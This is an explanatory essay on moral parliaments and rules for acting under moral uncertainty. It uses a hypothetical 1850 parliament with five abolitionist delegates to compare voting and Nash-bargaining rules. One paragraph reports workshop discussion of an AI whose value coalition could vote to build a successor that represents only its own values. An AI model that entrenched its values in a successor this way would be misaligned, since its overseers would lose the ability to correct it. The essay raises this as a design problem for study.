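# How much influence a moral parliament gives to a small but correct minority view

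## What a moral parliament is, and the problem of the correct minority

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when unsure which moral view is correct. The decision-maker imagines a parliament and gives each moral view delegates in proportion to how likely the view seems to be true. The delegates bargain, then vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) set out the idea in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. Other philosophers have since worked on more exact versions and compared them with rules that don't use delegates.

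People might want such a procedure to give them some protection against the moral mistakes of their own time. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, a fairly careful person could conclude that morality probably doesn't require abolition and give abolitionism a few seats in a hundred, even though the abolitionists were right. The problem is how much influence those seats would have given abolitionism, and whether a procedure that gave it a lot would have given just as much to minority views that were wrong.

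### Deciding without knowing which moral view is true

The book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) starts with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all of this, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, so she can't tell whether she is obliged to give the money away. Her uncertainty is moral, so more facts about malaria or restaurants would not remove it.

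We can describe her position with two kinds of numbers. Her credence in a view is how strongly she believes it is correct, from 0 to 1. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 in a demanding view on which she must buy the nets and 0.7 in a relaxed view on which the meal is fine. The choiceworthiness of an option is how good or bad it is according to one view, or, as MacAskill and colleagues put it, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The nets might be much more choiceworthy than the meal on the demanding view, but slightly less choiceworthy on the relaxed view.

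The words "far" and "a little" raise a difficulty. Many of the rules for moral uncertainty treat choiceworthiness like temperature in Celsius, where one gap can be twice as large as another but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Nothing so far determines how to convert a degree on Alice's demanding view into a degree on her relaxed one. The conversion requires an intertheoretic comparison, which is a claim about how large a gain on one view is relative to a gain on another. Bostrom gives a hard case. An act raises total happiness by 5 units and lowers average happiness by 2, and the agent is split between total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of happiness) and average utilitarianism (maximise happiness per head). She has to weigh the 5 against the 2, but neither theory provides an exchange rate. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds such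 exchange rates arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues think that intertheoretic comparisons often make sense.

Some philosophers reject the whole enterprise because they think Alice ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of her doubts. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, objects that this gives too little guidance to someone who has to act. MacAskill and colleagues answer these philosophers with an example. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value, but she finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one of these views and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animals turn out not to count. If that is right, a view Jane thinks less likely can still affect what she should do.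 The case is easy, though, because Jane gives up nothing on either view by choosing the risotto, whereas ending slavery meant a loss according to the views that accepted it.

### Bostrom's proposal

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, trace the moral parliament to a suggestion that Bostrom made in 2006 and then developed with Ord. In the version Bostrom posted on 1 January 2009, the agent assigns probabilities to a set of mutually exclusive moral theories, and each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain with one another for support on various issues and then vote. Bostrom has them believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes, for example, has a 30 per cent chance. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. Without this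 false belief, a bloc with 51 seats out of 100 would have no reason to bargain.

He then writes that more probable theories get more influence, but that "even a relatively weak theory can still get its way on some issues", and the abolitionist's prospects depend on this claim. A weak theory does this by giving up influence on questions that matter more to the other delegates. He gives the example of a person with 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in moral egoism, the view that one should serve only one's own interests. The parliament would mostly do what is best for the egoist, but it would make concessions where the utilitarian delegates care most. The person might therefore give part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity) and live selfishly otherwise.

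That example is an easy case. The utilitarian delegates want part of the budget and have little reason to fight over how the person spends an ordinary evening, so the two sides can trade. The outcome is much less clear when both sides care most about the same question and want opposite things, as a slaveholder and an abolitionist roughly do.

Bostrom called the model a metaphor and said that he and Ord did not think it was exactly correct. In a follow-up comment, reprinted in the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that it had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which tactics, such as blackmail, to forbid. Greaves similarly objects that the model is underspecified without rules for the bargaining and the vote. The claim about weak theories may therefore be true under some versions of these rules and false under others.

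### The 1850 parliament

Someone in 1850 with a credence of 0.95 in views on which slavery is acceptable and 0.05 in abolitionism would have a parliament with 95 delegates for the first group and 5 abolitionists. For simplicity, the 95 can be treated as a single bloc. The seats reflect her credence in each view, not how many people hold it. Her 0.05 credence in abolitionism may not be the one she *should* have had, and MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether a rule should use the credences people actually have or the ones they ought to have.

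She has three options: keep slavery, free the slaves gradually while paying their owners, or abolish slavery at once.

| Option | Majority view (95 delegates) | Abolitionist view (5 delegates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep slavery | 1 | 0 |
| Gradual compensated emancipation | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Immediate abolition | 0 | 1 |

Each column runs from 0 for that view's worst option to 1 for its best. In the middle row, the abolitionists' 0.5 means that their delegates are indifferent between getting gradual emancipation for certain and tossing a coin between immediate abolition and no change. The majority's 0.9 means that its delegates are indifferent between gradual emancipation and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of keeping slavery and a 10 per cent chance of immediate abolition.

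The numbers are illustrative, and many real slaveholders would have rated compensated emancipation well below 0.9. The two scales also aren't comparable, so although both columns stop at 1, the two sides don't necessarily have equally much at stake. Multiplying every figure in the abolitionist column by a million would not change the view it describes, because only the ratios between gaps within a column matter.

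The example also challenges Bostrom's claim, because the delegates for his weak theory win their key issue by conceding others, and here there are no others to concede. The first comment in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion describes the simplest version of this problem, a single decision between two options. A is vastly worse than B under one theory and a tiny bit better under another, which is slightly more probable. The commenter argued that any parliamentary model will then choose A, which looks like a bad outcome. The 1850 parliament is slightly less stark because it includes a compromise. Newberry and Ord expect more room for compromise as the decisions get broader, up to a single sitting that settles every choice in a person's life, though they concede that nobody could work through such a sitting in practice.

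### Following the most probable view

A much simpler rule than any parliament is to act on whichever moral theory one finds most credible. Its critics call it My Favourite Theory, a name that Gustafsson credits to Lockhart. Under this rule, the person in 1850 would keep slavery whether the abolitionists had 5 seats or 49, and however terrible slavery was according to the abolitionists. Newberry and Ord observe that the rule, recast as a parliament, gives absolute power to the largest party. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show how odd this is with a near tie. The rule picks an option when one has 51 per cent credence that it is slightly better than the alternative and 49 per cent credence that it is enormously worse.

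Defenders of the rule reply that "enormously worse" on one view and "slightly better" on another are measured on different scales, and that if there is no way to convert between them, it makes no sense to call one difference bigger than the other. Gustafsson, who once defended the rule this way, still thinks the reply is a good one but has given up the rule for a different reason.

Suppose a woman divides her credence equally between two theories and is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them, but she doesn't know which. It will raise her credence in that theory from 0.5 to, say, 0.6. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the bold option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is true, the chance that the argument favours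 it is 0.6, so by that theory's measure the bold policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, against 4 for playing safe. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true. Her plan is therefore worse than playing safe by the standards of both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing value between them. Gustafsson extends the argument to several other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

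My Favourite Theory also has a problem with what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord imagine somebody with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each variant gets 9 per cent, so egoism is the favourite. The same could happen in 1850. If the 95 delegates are divided equally among twenty defences of slavery, such as one resting on scripture and another on property rights, each party has 4.75 seats. The 5 abolitionists are then the largest party, and My Favourite Theory selects immediate abolition. That is the right result, but it depends on how finely the opposition was divided, and a mistaken view with 5 per cent would have won in the same way. My Favourite Option fixes this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, but slavery then has 95 per cent behind it again and the minority has no influence.

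### What to ask of a rule, and what influence means

A better rule should meet two demands. First, it should give the abolitionist view real influence while it still has only 5 delegates. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on moral credences for AI systems, defines a weaker condition: if some theory gives grounds for preferring one option to another, the rule must also prefer that option under at least one distribution of credence. My Favourite Theory meets this condition because abolition wins once the abolitionists are the largest party, but it gives them no influence in 1850, when they have only 5 delegates.

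The second demand is to avoid what is usually called fanaticism, where a fringe view dominates decisions merely because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who gave this theory a tiny credence and took its stakes at face value could end up basing most of her decisions on it.

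These demands conflict. A rule of this kind takes credences and scores as inputs, but not whether a view is true. To a person who accepts slavery, abolitionism is an improbable view that treats something ordinary and widespread as a monstrous wrong. The insect theory also fits that description. It may well have a lower credence, and a rule can use that difference, but the rule can't favour abolitionism for being correct.

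*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training software agents, proposes one standard for fair influence, called "Proportional Say", under which a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of the numbers in its scoring. The paper acknowledges that this principle has several possible mathematical readings, which can lead to different decisions. Five per cent of the influence could mean a 5 per cent chance of immediate abolition and a 95 per cent chance of no change, which is worth 0.05 on the abolitionist's scale. It could also mean a guaranteed concession, here gradual emancipation, which is worth 0.5 on that scale, ten times as much. Or it could mean control of the outcome, with immediate abolition chosen and 95 delegates overruled.

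Greaves describes someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and has 10 per cent credence that it is seriously wrong. If she weights the choiceworthiness each view assigns to an option by her credence in that view, and picks the option with the highest total, she will probably give up meat, as the minority view recommends. Under the bargaining rule that Greaves examines, she eats meat with a probability of 90 per cent and follows the minority view with a probability of only 10 per cent.

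Bostrom's statement mixes two of the meanings. "Get its way" suggests control of an issue, but the egoist in his example gives away part of an income, which is a concession. The 5 abolitionists could end slavery now if they controlled the issue, whereas a concession would end it in stages, with payment to the owners.

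## The case for seats, bargaining and a vote

Newberry and Ord treat the moral parliament as a family of possible rules. Real parliaments vote in many ways, and every voting method has at least one theoretical defect. To get verdicts from the model, Newberry and Ord have to specify how delegates vote and what they vote on. They tentatively favour proportional chances voting and rely on common sense to set the agenda.

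### Proportional chances voting

In a parliament of 100 delegates, each has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can negotiate by trading a vote on one motion for a vote on another, putting new options on the ballot, or agreeing to vote together for a compromise. Each delegate then votes for a single option, as in a plurality election, but a lottery weighted by votes picks the winner, so an option with 12 of the 100 votes has a 12 per cent chance of winning.

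Voting theorists call a similar procedure "random dictator", in which one randomly chosen voter decides for everybody. Newberry and Ord avoid the name because negotiation comes first in their procedure, so the winning ballot may be a vote for a compromise.

In the 1850 parliament, the 95 majority delegates would concede nothing under plurality voting to stop the 5 abolitionists voting for immediate abolition, because they win anyway. Under the lottery, those 5 votes give immediate abolition, the majority's worst outcome, a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. The majority therefore expects 0.95 on its own scale instead of 1, and would gain from any compromise it rated above 0.95, provided the abolitionists voted for it too. Newberry and Ord conclude that even parties with strong majorities have an incentive to make meaningful concessions.

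In 1850 the incentive is small. Gradual emancipation is worth 0.9 to the majority, so its 95 delegates would not agree to adopt it outright, but they might give it some of their votes. Suppose 30 delegates, including the 5 abolitionists, vote for gradual emancipation and the other 70 vote to keep slavery. The majority then expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the abolitionists expect 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Both do better than the 0.95 and 0.05 they would get without a deal. The majority gains from such a deal as long as fewer than 50 delegates vote for gradual emancipation. The number would depend on how the two sides bargain, which the voting rule doesn't determine.

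The lottery also can't produce these deals by itself. In *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, a study of voting in groups of people, Heitzig and Simmons point out that when a randomly drawn ballot decides, voters have "no incentive whatsoever" to mark a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. If one of the 95 switches alone to gradual emancipation, 1 per cent of the probability moves from an option worth 1 to an option worth 0.9. The switch benefits that delegate only if the abolitionists switch in return, so the delegates need promises they can rely on.

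Newberry and Ord assume that delegates can make such deals. Heitzig and Simmons build the promises into the ballot. In their method, MaxParC, each voter rates every option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 13 means that the voter approves the option if fewer than 13 per cent of voters do not approve it. The method then draws one ballot at random and, from the options approved on it, picks the one that the most voters approve. If there are options that every voter has rated above zero, one of them is certain to win.

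### Kira's dinner

In Newberry and Ord's main example, a woman called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between three forms of utilitarianism and a rule against ever eating pork. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts all three. Each utilitarian view permits only the option that produces the most welfare by its own count.

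| Option | Human Welfare (40 delegates) | Vertebrate Welfare (30) | Animal Welfare (10) | No Pork (20) | Delegates whose view permits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pork pie | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted | 50 |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted | 30 |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, because Human Welfare is the largest party. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which the views of 50 delegates permit. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict, but they think the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry, even though the fewest delegates hold views that permit it. They reason that 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie, 10 firmly oppose the clams in the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the lentils. Every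 vote for the pie raises its chance of winning, so the 60 have a reason to bargain with its supporters to vote for something else. The 10 have the same reason to bargain with supporters of the linguine.

This verdict assumes that the 10 delegates for Animal Welfare have something to bargain with. On rankings alone, the linguine looks like the better compromise, since it is the best or joint best option for 50 delegates and the second best for the 40 in Human Welfare, who rank the curry last. The curry would get the most votes only if some of those 40 backed it, or some of the 30 delegates for Vertebrate Welfare, who prefer the linguine. They might do so readily if dinner mattered little to them and the 10 could offer support on other issues.

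### Why high stakes bring no extra seats

The parliament is meant to resist fanaticism by letting credence alone set the number of delegates. Newberry and Ord argue that a view therefore can't get more influence overall by treating more situations as high-stakes. Suppose their insect theory has one delegate. She has one vote on each motion, however terrible she thinks insect deaths are. If she regards every harvest and car journey as a massacre, she has to spread the same bargaining power over all of them. Multiplying all her scores by a million would change none of her trades, because she decides what to give up by comparing her own issues only with one another.

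A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion describes this as a cap on each faction's power. A faction with an extreme opinion on one issue can express it only by being more willing to trade other things away. The parliament therefore responds to how much a view's delegates care about one issue compared with their other issues, but not to how much they care compared with other delegates.

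The cap applies to the abolitionists too. They can't get a sixth vote by pointing out how monstrous slavery is, and with slavery as the only issue they have nothing to trade. Greaves finds the same limit in her bargaining version of the parliament, where relative stakes affect the outcome when there are many issues to bargain over but not when there are only two options.

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the rule Greaves applied to eating meat, which weights each view's score by its credence and adds the results. Suppose two views share a scale. Option A scores 10 on the first view and 1 on the second, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 6 on both. With 60 per cent credence in the first view and 40 per cent in the second, MEC chooses A, which totals 6.4, over C, which totals 6, although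 A is barely tolerable on the second view. MEC chooses C only when the credence in each view is between about 44 and 56 per cent.

A parliament can choose C more often than MEC does. If 60 delegates voted for A and 40 for B, the two sides would expect 6.4 and 4.6 on their respective scales. If 80 voted for C and 20 for A, they would expect 6.8 and 5, so both would accept that deal. If C scored only 5 on both views, MEC would never choose it. Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments could, but delegates who expect a lottery and care about average results would also reject it, because at equal credences a lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to each side.

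### Bargaining under a lottery, deciding by plurality

A real lottery will sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord accept that the method's virtues may look less compelling after this happens. They therefore keep Bostrom's device, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

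The 1850 parliament shows how this device can disadvantage the minority. If the only options are keeping slavery and abolishing it immediately, no compromise is available and the vote is 95 to 5 against abolition. Abolition has a 5 per cent chance if the lottery is real and no chance if the option with the most votes wins.

Adding gradual emancipation to the ballot does not help the abolitionists under plurality. As the earlier calculation showed, the majority gains from a deal only if fewer than 50 delegates vote for gradual emancipation. In any such deal, more than half the delegates still vote to keep slavery, so slavery stays. Because of the false belief, the majority makes a concession, but under plurality it has no effect on the outcome. If the majority instead rated gradual emancipation at 0.97, for example, all 100 delegates could vote for it, and it would win under either rule. The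 false belief can therefore produce a compromise that requires the majority to give up very little, but not the one in this example.

The alternative is to accept the lottery and its bad draws. In an earlier version of their study, *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions to estimate how much lotteries reduce voters' satisfaction. Each voter's satisfaction ranged from 0 per cent for the least preferred option to 100 per cent for the favourite. It averaged around 67 per cent under plurality voting, 61 per cent under MaxParC and 57 per cent under random ballot. The loss was modest for these simulated voters, but a bad draw in a moral parliament may be much worse than a disappointing group choice.

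### Holding the vote every year

A 5 per cent chance looks more valuable if the vote is repeated. Suppose the person in 1850 really draws lots and holds a new vote every year, with the same 5 of the 100 delegates for abolition. The probability that abolition loses 14 times in a row is 0.95^14, or about 0.49, so the chance of at least one win in 14 years is about 51 per cent.

That figure matters only if a win lasts. If slavery can return at the next vote, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will, and the enslaved would be free for one year in twenty on average. Five seats are worth a great deal if abolition is permanent once it wins, because the average wait is then 20 years and slavery almost certainly ends within a century.

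But permanent wins would help mistaken views too. A view with a single seat would have about a 13 per cent chance of winning at least once within 14 years, and a better than even chance within 69. If its preferred act were irreversible, one win would be enough to impose it permanently. And if the vote is actually decided by plurality, repeating it doesn't help the abolitionists, who lose 95 to 5 every year.

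Heitzig and Simmons's 2020 version makes the related point that the fairness of lotteries comes from averaging over many decisions. Few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator, but tossing coins for the couple's everyday decisions is easier to accept because the stakes are lower and the advantages even out. Deciding whether to keep slavery is much more like choosing the dictator.

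Repeated votes also give the majority a chance to remove the minority. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion reports that two workshops in Boston considered an AI whose values form a voting body. When the AI designs a more powerful successor, a coalition of its values could vote for one that represents only them. None of the voting systems the workshops tried reliably prevented this. The equivalent in 1850 would be a motion to take away the abolitionists' seats. Another participant replied that delegates who believe in the lottery and don't yet know whom such motions will target would be wise to agree in advance to reject them. He conceded that some might refuse, depending on how much they expected to gain from later negotiations.

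### Split votes

The false belief in a lottery can also make a large majority lose by accident. The *Polymath-style attack* discussion reproduces this argument from a comment credited to Harras. Suppose that most delegates think it very important to avoid option X. They favour different alternatives, but don't much mind which of these wins. If they knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would unite behind one alternative. Because they believe in the lottery, they see no point in uniting, since moving votes between alternatives leaves the chance of X unchanged. Their votes stay split, and X can win with a small share.

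In 1850 this would help the abolitionists. Suppose the 95 delegates belong to 24 groups of at most four, and each group votes for its own version of the slave laws. Immediate abolition then wins with five votes. As with My Favourite Theory, the right result depends on how the opposition happens to be divided. Newberry and Ord say that their parliament does not depend on how finely one divides up the moral theories, because delegates vote as individuals, but this example shows that the result can still depend on how finely one divides up the options.

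Negotiation is only a partial answer. The 24 groups could agree on a single set of slave laws if each preferred it to a lottery among all 24, but they have little reason to negotiate if they barely care which version passes.

Contributors to the discussion propose changing the voting method instead. One suggests holding only yes-or-no votes on single bills. Another suggests approval voting, in which the delegates could support every version of the slave laws they found acceptable. A third proposes eliminating options one round at a time, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds and believe that each round is the only one. Any of these methods would probably prevent the accident, but the abolitionists would then lose 95 to 5 again.

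### Cycles

Voting on two options at a time creates a different problem. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three theories. One ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. So whichever option she chooses, two-thirds of the delegates would have preferred a particular alternative.

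The order of the votes then determines the result. If A faces B first, A wins, and C then beats A. If B faces C first, B wins, and A then beats B. Whichever option enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. No such cycle can arise in the 1850 parliament while the 95 vote as a bloc, because the bloc wins every pairing, but one could arise if the majority split into several views that ranked the options differently.

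Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. They argue, based on a result of Nick Beckstead's about factual uncertainty, that it is nearly inevitable in any rule that avoids fanaticism. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* cites an older result, Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, if a voting system has no random element, always respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect the choice between two others, it must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship cannot give every theory a proportional say. The paper adds that random voting systems, a possible way around the theorem, have significant problems of their own.

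### One decision at a time, or all at once

The defect also raises the question of how much the parliament should decide in one sitting. If it votes on tariffs this year and on slavery next year, the abolitionist delegates might let the majority have its way on tariffs in return for a concession on slavery. They can't make that offer if each sitting deals with one issue and ignores the rest. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament of this kind can produce a series of decisions that is worse, by every theory's standards, than another series it could have chosen.

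The problem disappears only if the parliament settles everything in a single sitting, which nobody could do in practice. Such a sitting would also have trouble with moral learning. A person who settled everything in 1850 would do so with 5 abolitionist delegates, even if arguments she heard in 1855 would have raised the number to 40. To avoid this, the delegates would have to agree in advance on what to do after every possible change in her credences.

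Newberry and Ord settle for convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. That makes the method usable, but a minority's influence can then depend on which issues are grouped into one decision. The abolitionists would gain something to trade if the parliament considered slavery together with tariffs, railways and banking.

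The *Polymath-style attack* discussion contains two ideas for helping a minority that faces a single decision. In the first, the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, and agree on a policy for all the possible ones. The abolitionists could then give way on many questions that might never arise. The second, which its author calls "quite ugly", is to add dummy bills that will never take effect, without telling the delegates. The abolitionists could trade their votes on these bills for concessions on slavery. The majority would presumably refuse if it knew the votes were worthless.

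## What Nash bargaining gives a five per cent view

Under proportional chances voting, both sides of the 1850 parliament could gain if some of the 95 majority delegates voted for gradual emancipation, but the voting rule didn't determine how many would. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get a definite answer by replacing the vote with a negotiation between the moral views. They settle it with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from game theory. They think voting methods may suit views that only rank the options. Bargaining theory also uses information about how much better one option is than another.

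The formula needs a disagreement point, the outcome that follows if the views fail to agree. In a wage negotiation this might be a strike. There is no such outcome when one person weighs several moral theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say the task is simply to pick a disagreement point that gives satisfactory results. One candidate is the worst available outcome for each view. Another is a lottery in which each view's favourite option wins with probability equal to the view's credence. A third is an outcome fixed independently of the options' scores, such as doing nothing. The first is the easiest to apply in 1850, because each view's worst option already scores 0.

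### The weighted product

To apply the rule, the person in 1850 works out each view's gain from an option, which is the option's score minus the score of the disagreement point. She raises each gain to the power of the view's credence, multiplies the results and picks the option with the largest product:

(majority's gain)^0.95 × (abolitionists' gain)^0.05

She may also pick a lottery between options, which each view scores at its average value.

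| Outcome | Majority's gain | Abolitionists' gain | Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep slavery | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% chance of immediate abolition, otherwise keep slavery | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.820 |
| 50% chance of gradual emancipation, otherwise keep slavery | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.889 |
| Gradual emancipation for certain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.874 |
| Immediate abolition | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The coin toss between gradual emancipation and slavery has the highest product in the table, and no other lottery over the three options has a higher one.

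A 1 per cent rise in the majority's gain raises the Nash product about 19 times as much as a 1 per cent rise in the abolitionists' gain, because the views' weights are 0.95 and 0.05. But the smaller a view's gain, the larger any given improvement is in percentage terms. If either view gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule never chooses an outcome in which slavery is certain to continue.

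Multiplying all the abolitionists' numbers by a thousand multiplies every product in the table by 1,000^0.05, or about 1.41, so the order stays the same and the coin toss still wins. Greaves notes that the order also stays the same under any other separate rescaling of one theory's scores. The rule therefore needs no intertheoretic comparisons.

Dividing up the majority doesn't change the result either. If its 0.95 is split among twenty equivalent defences of slavery with 0.0475 each, their twenty factors multiply to give the original factor. Under My Favourite Theory, the same split made the abolitionists win.

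Greaves gives two reasons for choosing this formula over others. Game theorists have shown that it is the unique equilibrium of several sensible-looking bargaining procedures, and it also follows from several attractive sets of axioms. She adds that other bargaining solutions might perform differently. One limitation is that every view has to evaluate gambles by their average score, so the model can't include an abolitionist view that judges a gamble only by its worst possible result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't know how to adapt bargaining theory to include such a view.

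### A floor for the minority and a ceiling for the majority

Without gradual emancipation, the person has only two options and can choose any lottery between them. If q is the chance of immediate abolition, the majority's gain is 1 − q and the abolitionists' gain is q. A tiny increase in q raises the abolitionists' gain at a proportional rate of 1/q and lowers the majority's at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − q). Weighted by credence, these rates balance when 0.05/q = 0.95/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.05. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, in general, with two options and each view's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the solution is a lottery weighted by credence.

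When there are more options, the lottery becomes a minimum, so every view gets, on average, at least its credence share of the distance from its worst outcome to its best. Suppose instead that the rule chose an outcome worth only 0.03 to the abolitionists. The person could move 1 per cent of the probability from that outcome to immediate abolition, which would raise the abolitionists' average from 0.03 to 0.0397, or by about 32 per cent. The majority would lose at most 1 per cent of what it had, because it can't get less than zero in that 1 per cent of cases. Weighted by credence, the abolitionists' gain counts for roughly 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 and the majority's loss for 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The product would rise, so the original outcome can't have been the solution.

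The same argument works whenever a view with credence p gets less than a fraction p of its maximum gain. If it gets a fraction u, moving a small amount of probability to its favourite option raises its gain by a proportion (1 − u)/u per unit moved, while the other views' gains each fall by a proportion of at most 1. The move increases the credence-weighted Nash product if p(1 − u)/u is greater than 1 − p, which is true exactly when u is below p.

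The guarantee gives the abolitionists, whose view has 5 per cent credence, at least 0.05 and the majority at least 0.95, so the majority loses at most 5 per cent of its range. This limit is the same however many views share the remaining 5 per cent credence. With fifty fringe views at a credence of 0.001 each, the majority would still lose no more than 5 per cent.

These are averages, however, and a guaranteed 0.05 may turn out to be a ticket in a lottery that the abolitionists lose.

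### What a concession costs

Gradual emancipation lets the abolitionists do better than their minimum. If it has probability t, the majority's gain is 1 − 0.1t and the abolitionists' gain is 0.5t. The product is largest when 0.1t = 0.05, so t is 0.5. The majority then loses 5 per cent of its range, the most it can lose, and the abolitionists average 0.25. In the two-option lottery, the majority would lose just as much but the abolitionists would average only 0.05.

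In general, if a concession would lower the majority's utility by a fraction c of its range, a minority with credence p gets that concession with probability p/c, or with certainty if c is no more than p. The majority's expected loss is therefore at most a fraction p of its range, and the minority is more likely to get concessions that take less from the majority.

The result is sensitive to how much the majority loses from gradual emancipation. If the majority view rates gradual emancipation at 0.6 instead of 0.9, this loss, c, rises to 0.4 and the chance of emancipation falls from one in two to one in eight. At a rating of 0.4, the majority loses 0.6 from the compromise and the abolitionists gain only 0.5, so a lottery between the two extremes serves both sides better. That lottery returns the abolitionists to a 5 per cent chance of immediate abolition.

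By contrast, how much the abolitionists value the compromise hardly matters. The p/c rule applies as long as the minority gains a larger fraction of its range from the concession than the majority loses of its own. If the abolitionists rated gradual emancipation at 0.2 instead of 0.5, its chance would still be one in two.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Example 4, which includes a compromise option, fits the rule. Its options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). They report that the middle option is certain to be chosen whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each theory loses 0.3 of its range when the middle option replaces its favourite, so the less probable theory needs a credence of at least 0.3 to get the middle option for certain. With a credence of 0.05, it would get that option with a probability of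 0.05/0.3, or one in six.

This assumes that the person is willing to act on a lottery. If she refuses, she must choose among the three pure options. Keeping slavery and abolishing it immediately both have a product of zero, so gradual emancipation is certain to win. That helps the abolitionists, but a view with a credence of one in a million would win the same concession, even if it left the majority with only a hundredth of its range. The lotteries keep a tiny minority's gains proportionate to its credence.

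Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different objection to lotteries. In their example, James has a charity budget and is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with improving animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. If every pound given to a cause does the same amount of good, the Nash rule can recommend splitting the budget in proportion to his credences. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends the same proportional split with a different bargaining theory. But under the Nash rule, it is just as good for James to give the whole budget to one cause chosen by a suitably weighted lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the lottery instead.

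This indifference arises because the rule averages over chance before it compares the views. It penalises outcomes that are good on average for one theory and bad for another, but not outcomes that are a gamble for both. In 1850, a law that reliably freed enough people to be worth 0.25 to the abolitionists, at a loss of 0.05 to the majority, would rank equally with the coin toss, even though the coin toss carries an even chance that nobody goes free.

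### Trading slavery against tariffs

The abolitionists had nothing to trade when slavery was the only issue. Suppose the parliament now settles slavery together with tariffs, railways and banking, and the two sides disagree on all of them. Slavery makes up 90 per cent of what the abolitionists care about and 30 per cent of what the majority cares about. Assume for simplicity that slavery can only continue or end immediately.

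The natural bargain is to abolish slavery and let the majority decide everything else. The majority loses 0.3 of its range under this bargain, so the bargain has a probability of 0.05/0.3, or one in six. That is more than three times the 5 per cent chance the abolitionists had when slavery was the only issue. If slavery were only 5 per cent of what the majority cared about, abolition would be certain.

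A view might well give slavery so little weight if it defends slavery in passing, but not if it treats slavery as the foundation of property and social order. In the second case, the trade raises the abolitionists' chances only modestly.

Adding gradual emancipation as an option changes the result again, because under it the majority loses a tenth of what slavery is worth to it. If slavery makes up 30 per cent of the majority's concerns, the loss is 0.03, which is below 0.05, so the parliament is certain to choose gradual emancipation. This remains true until slavery makes up more than half of the majority's concerns.

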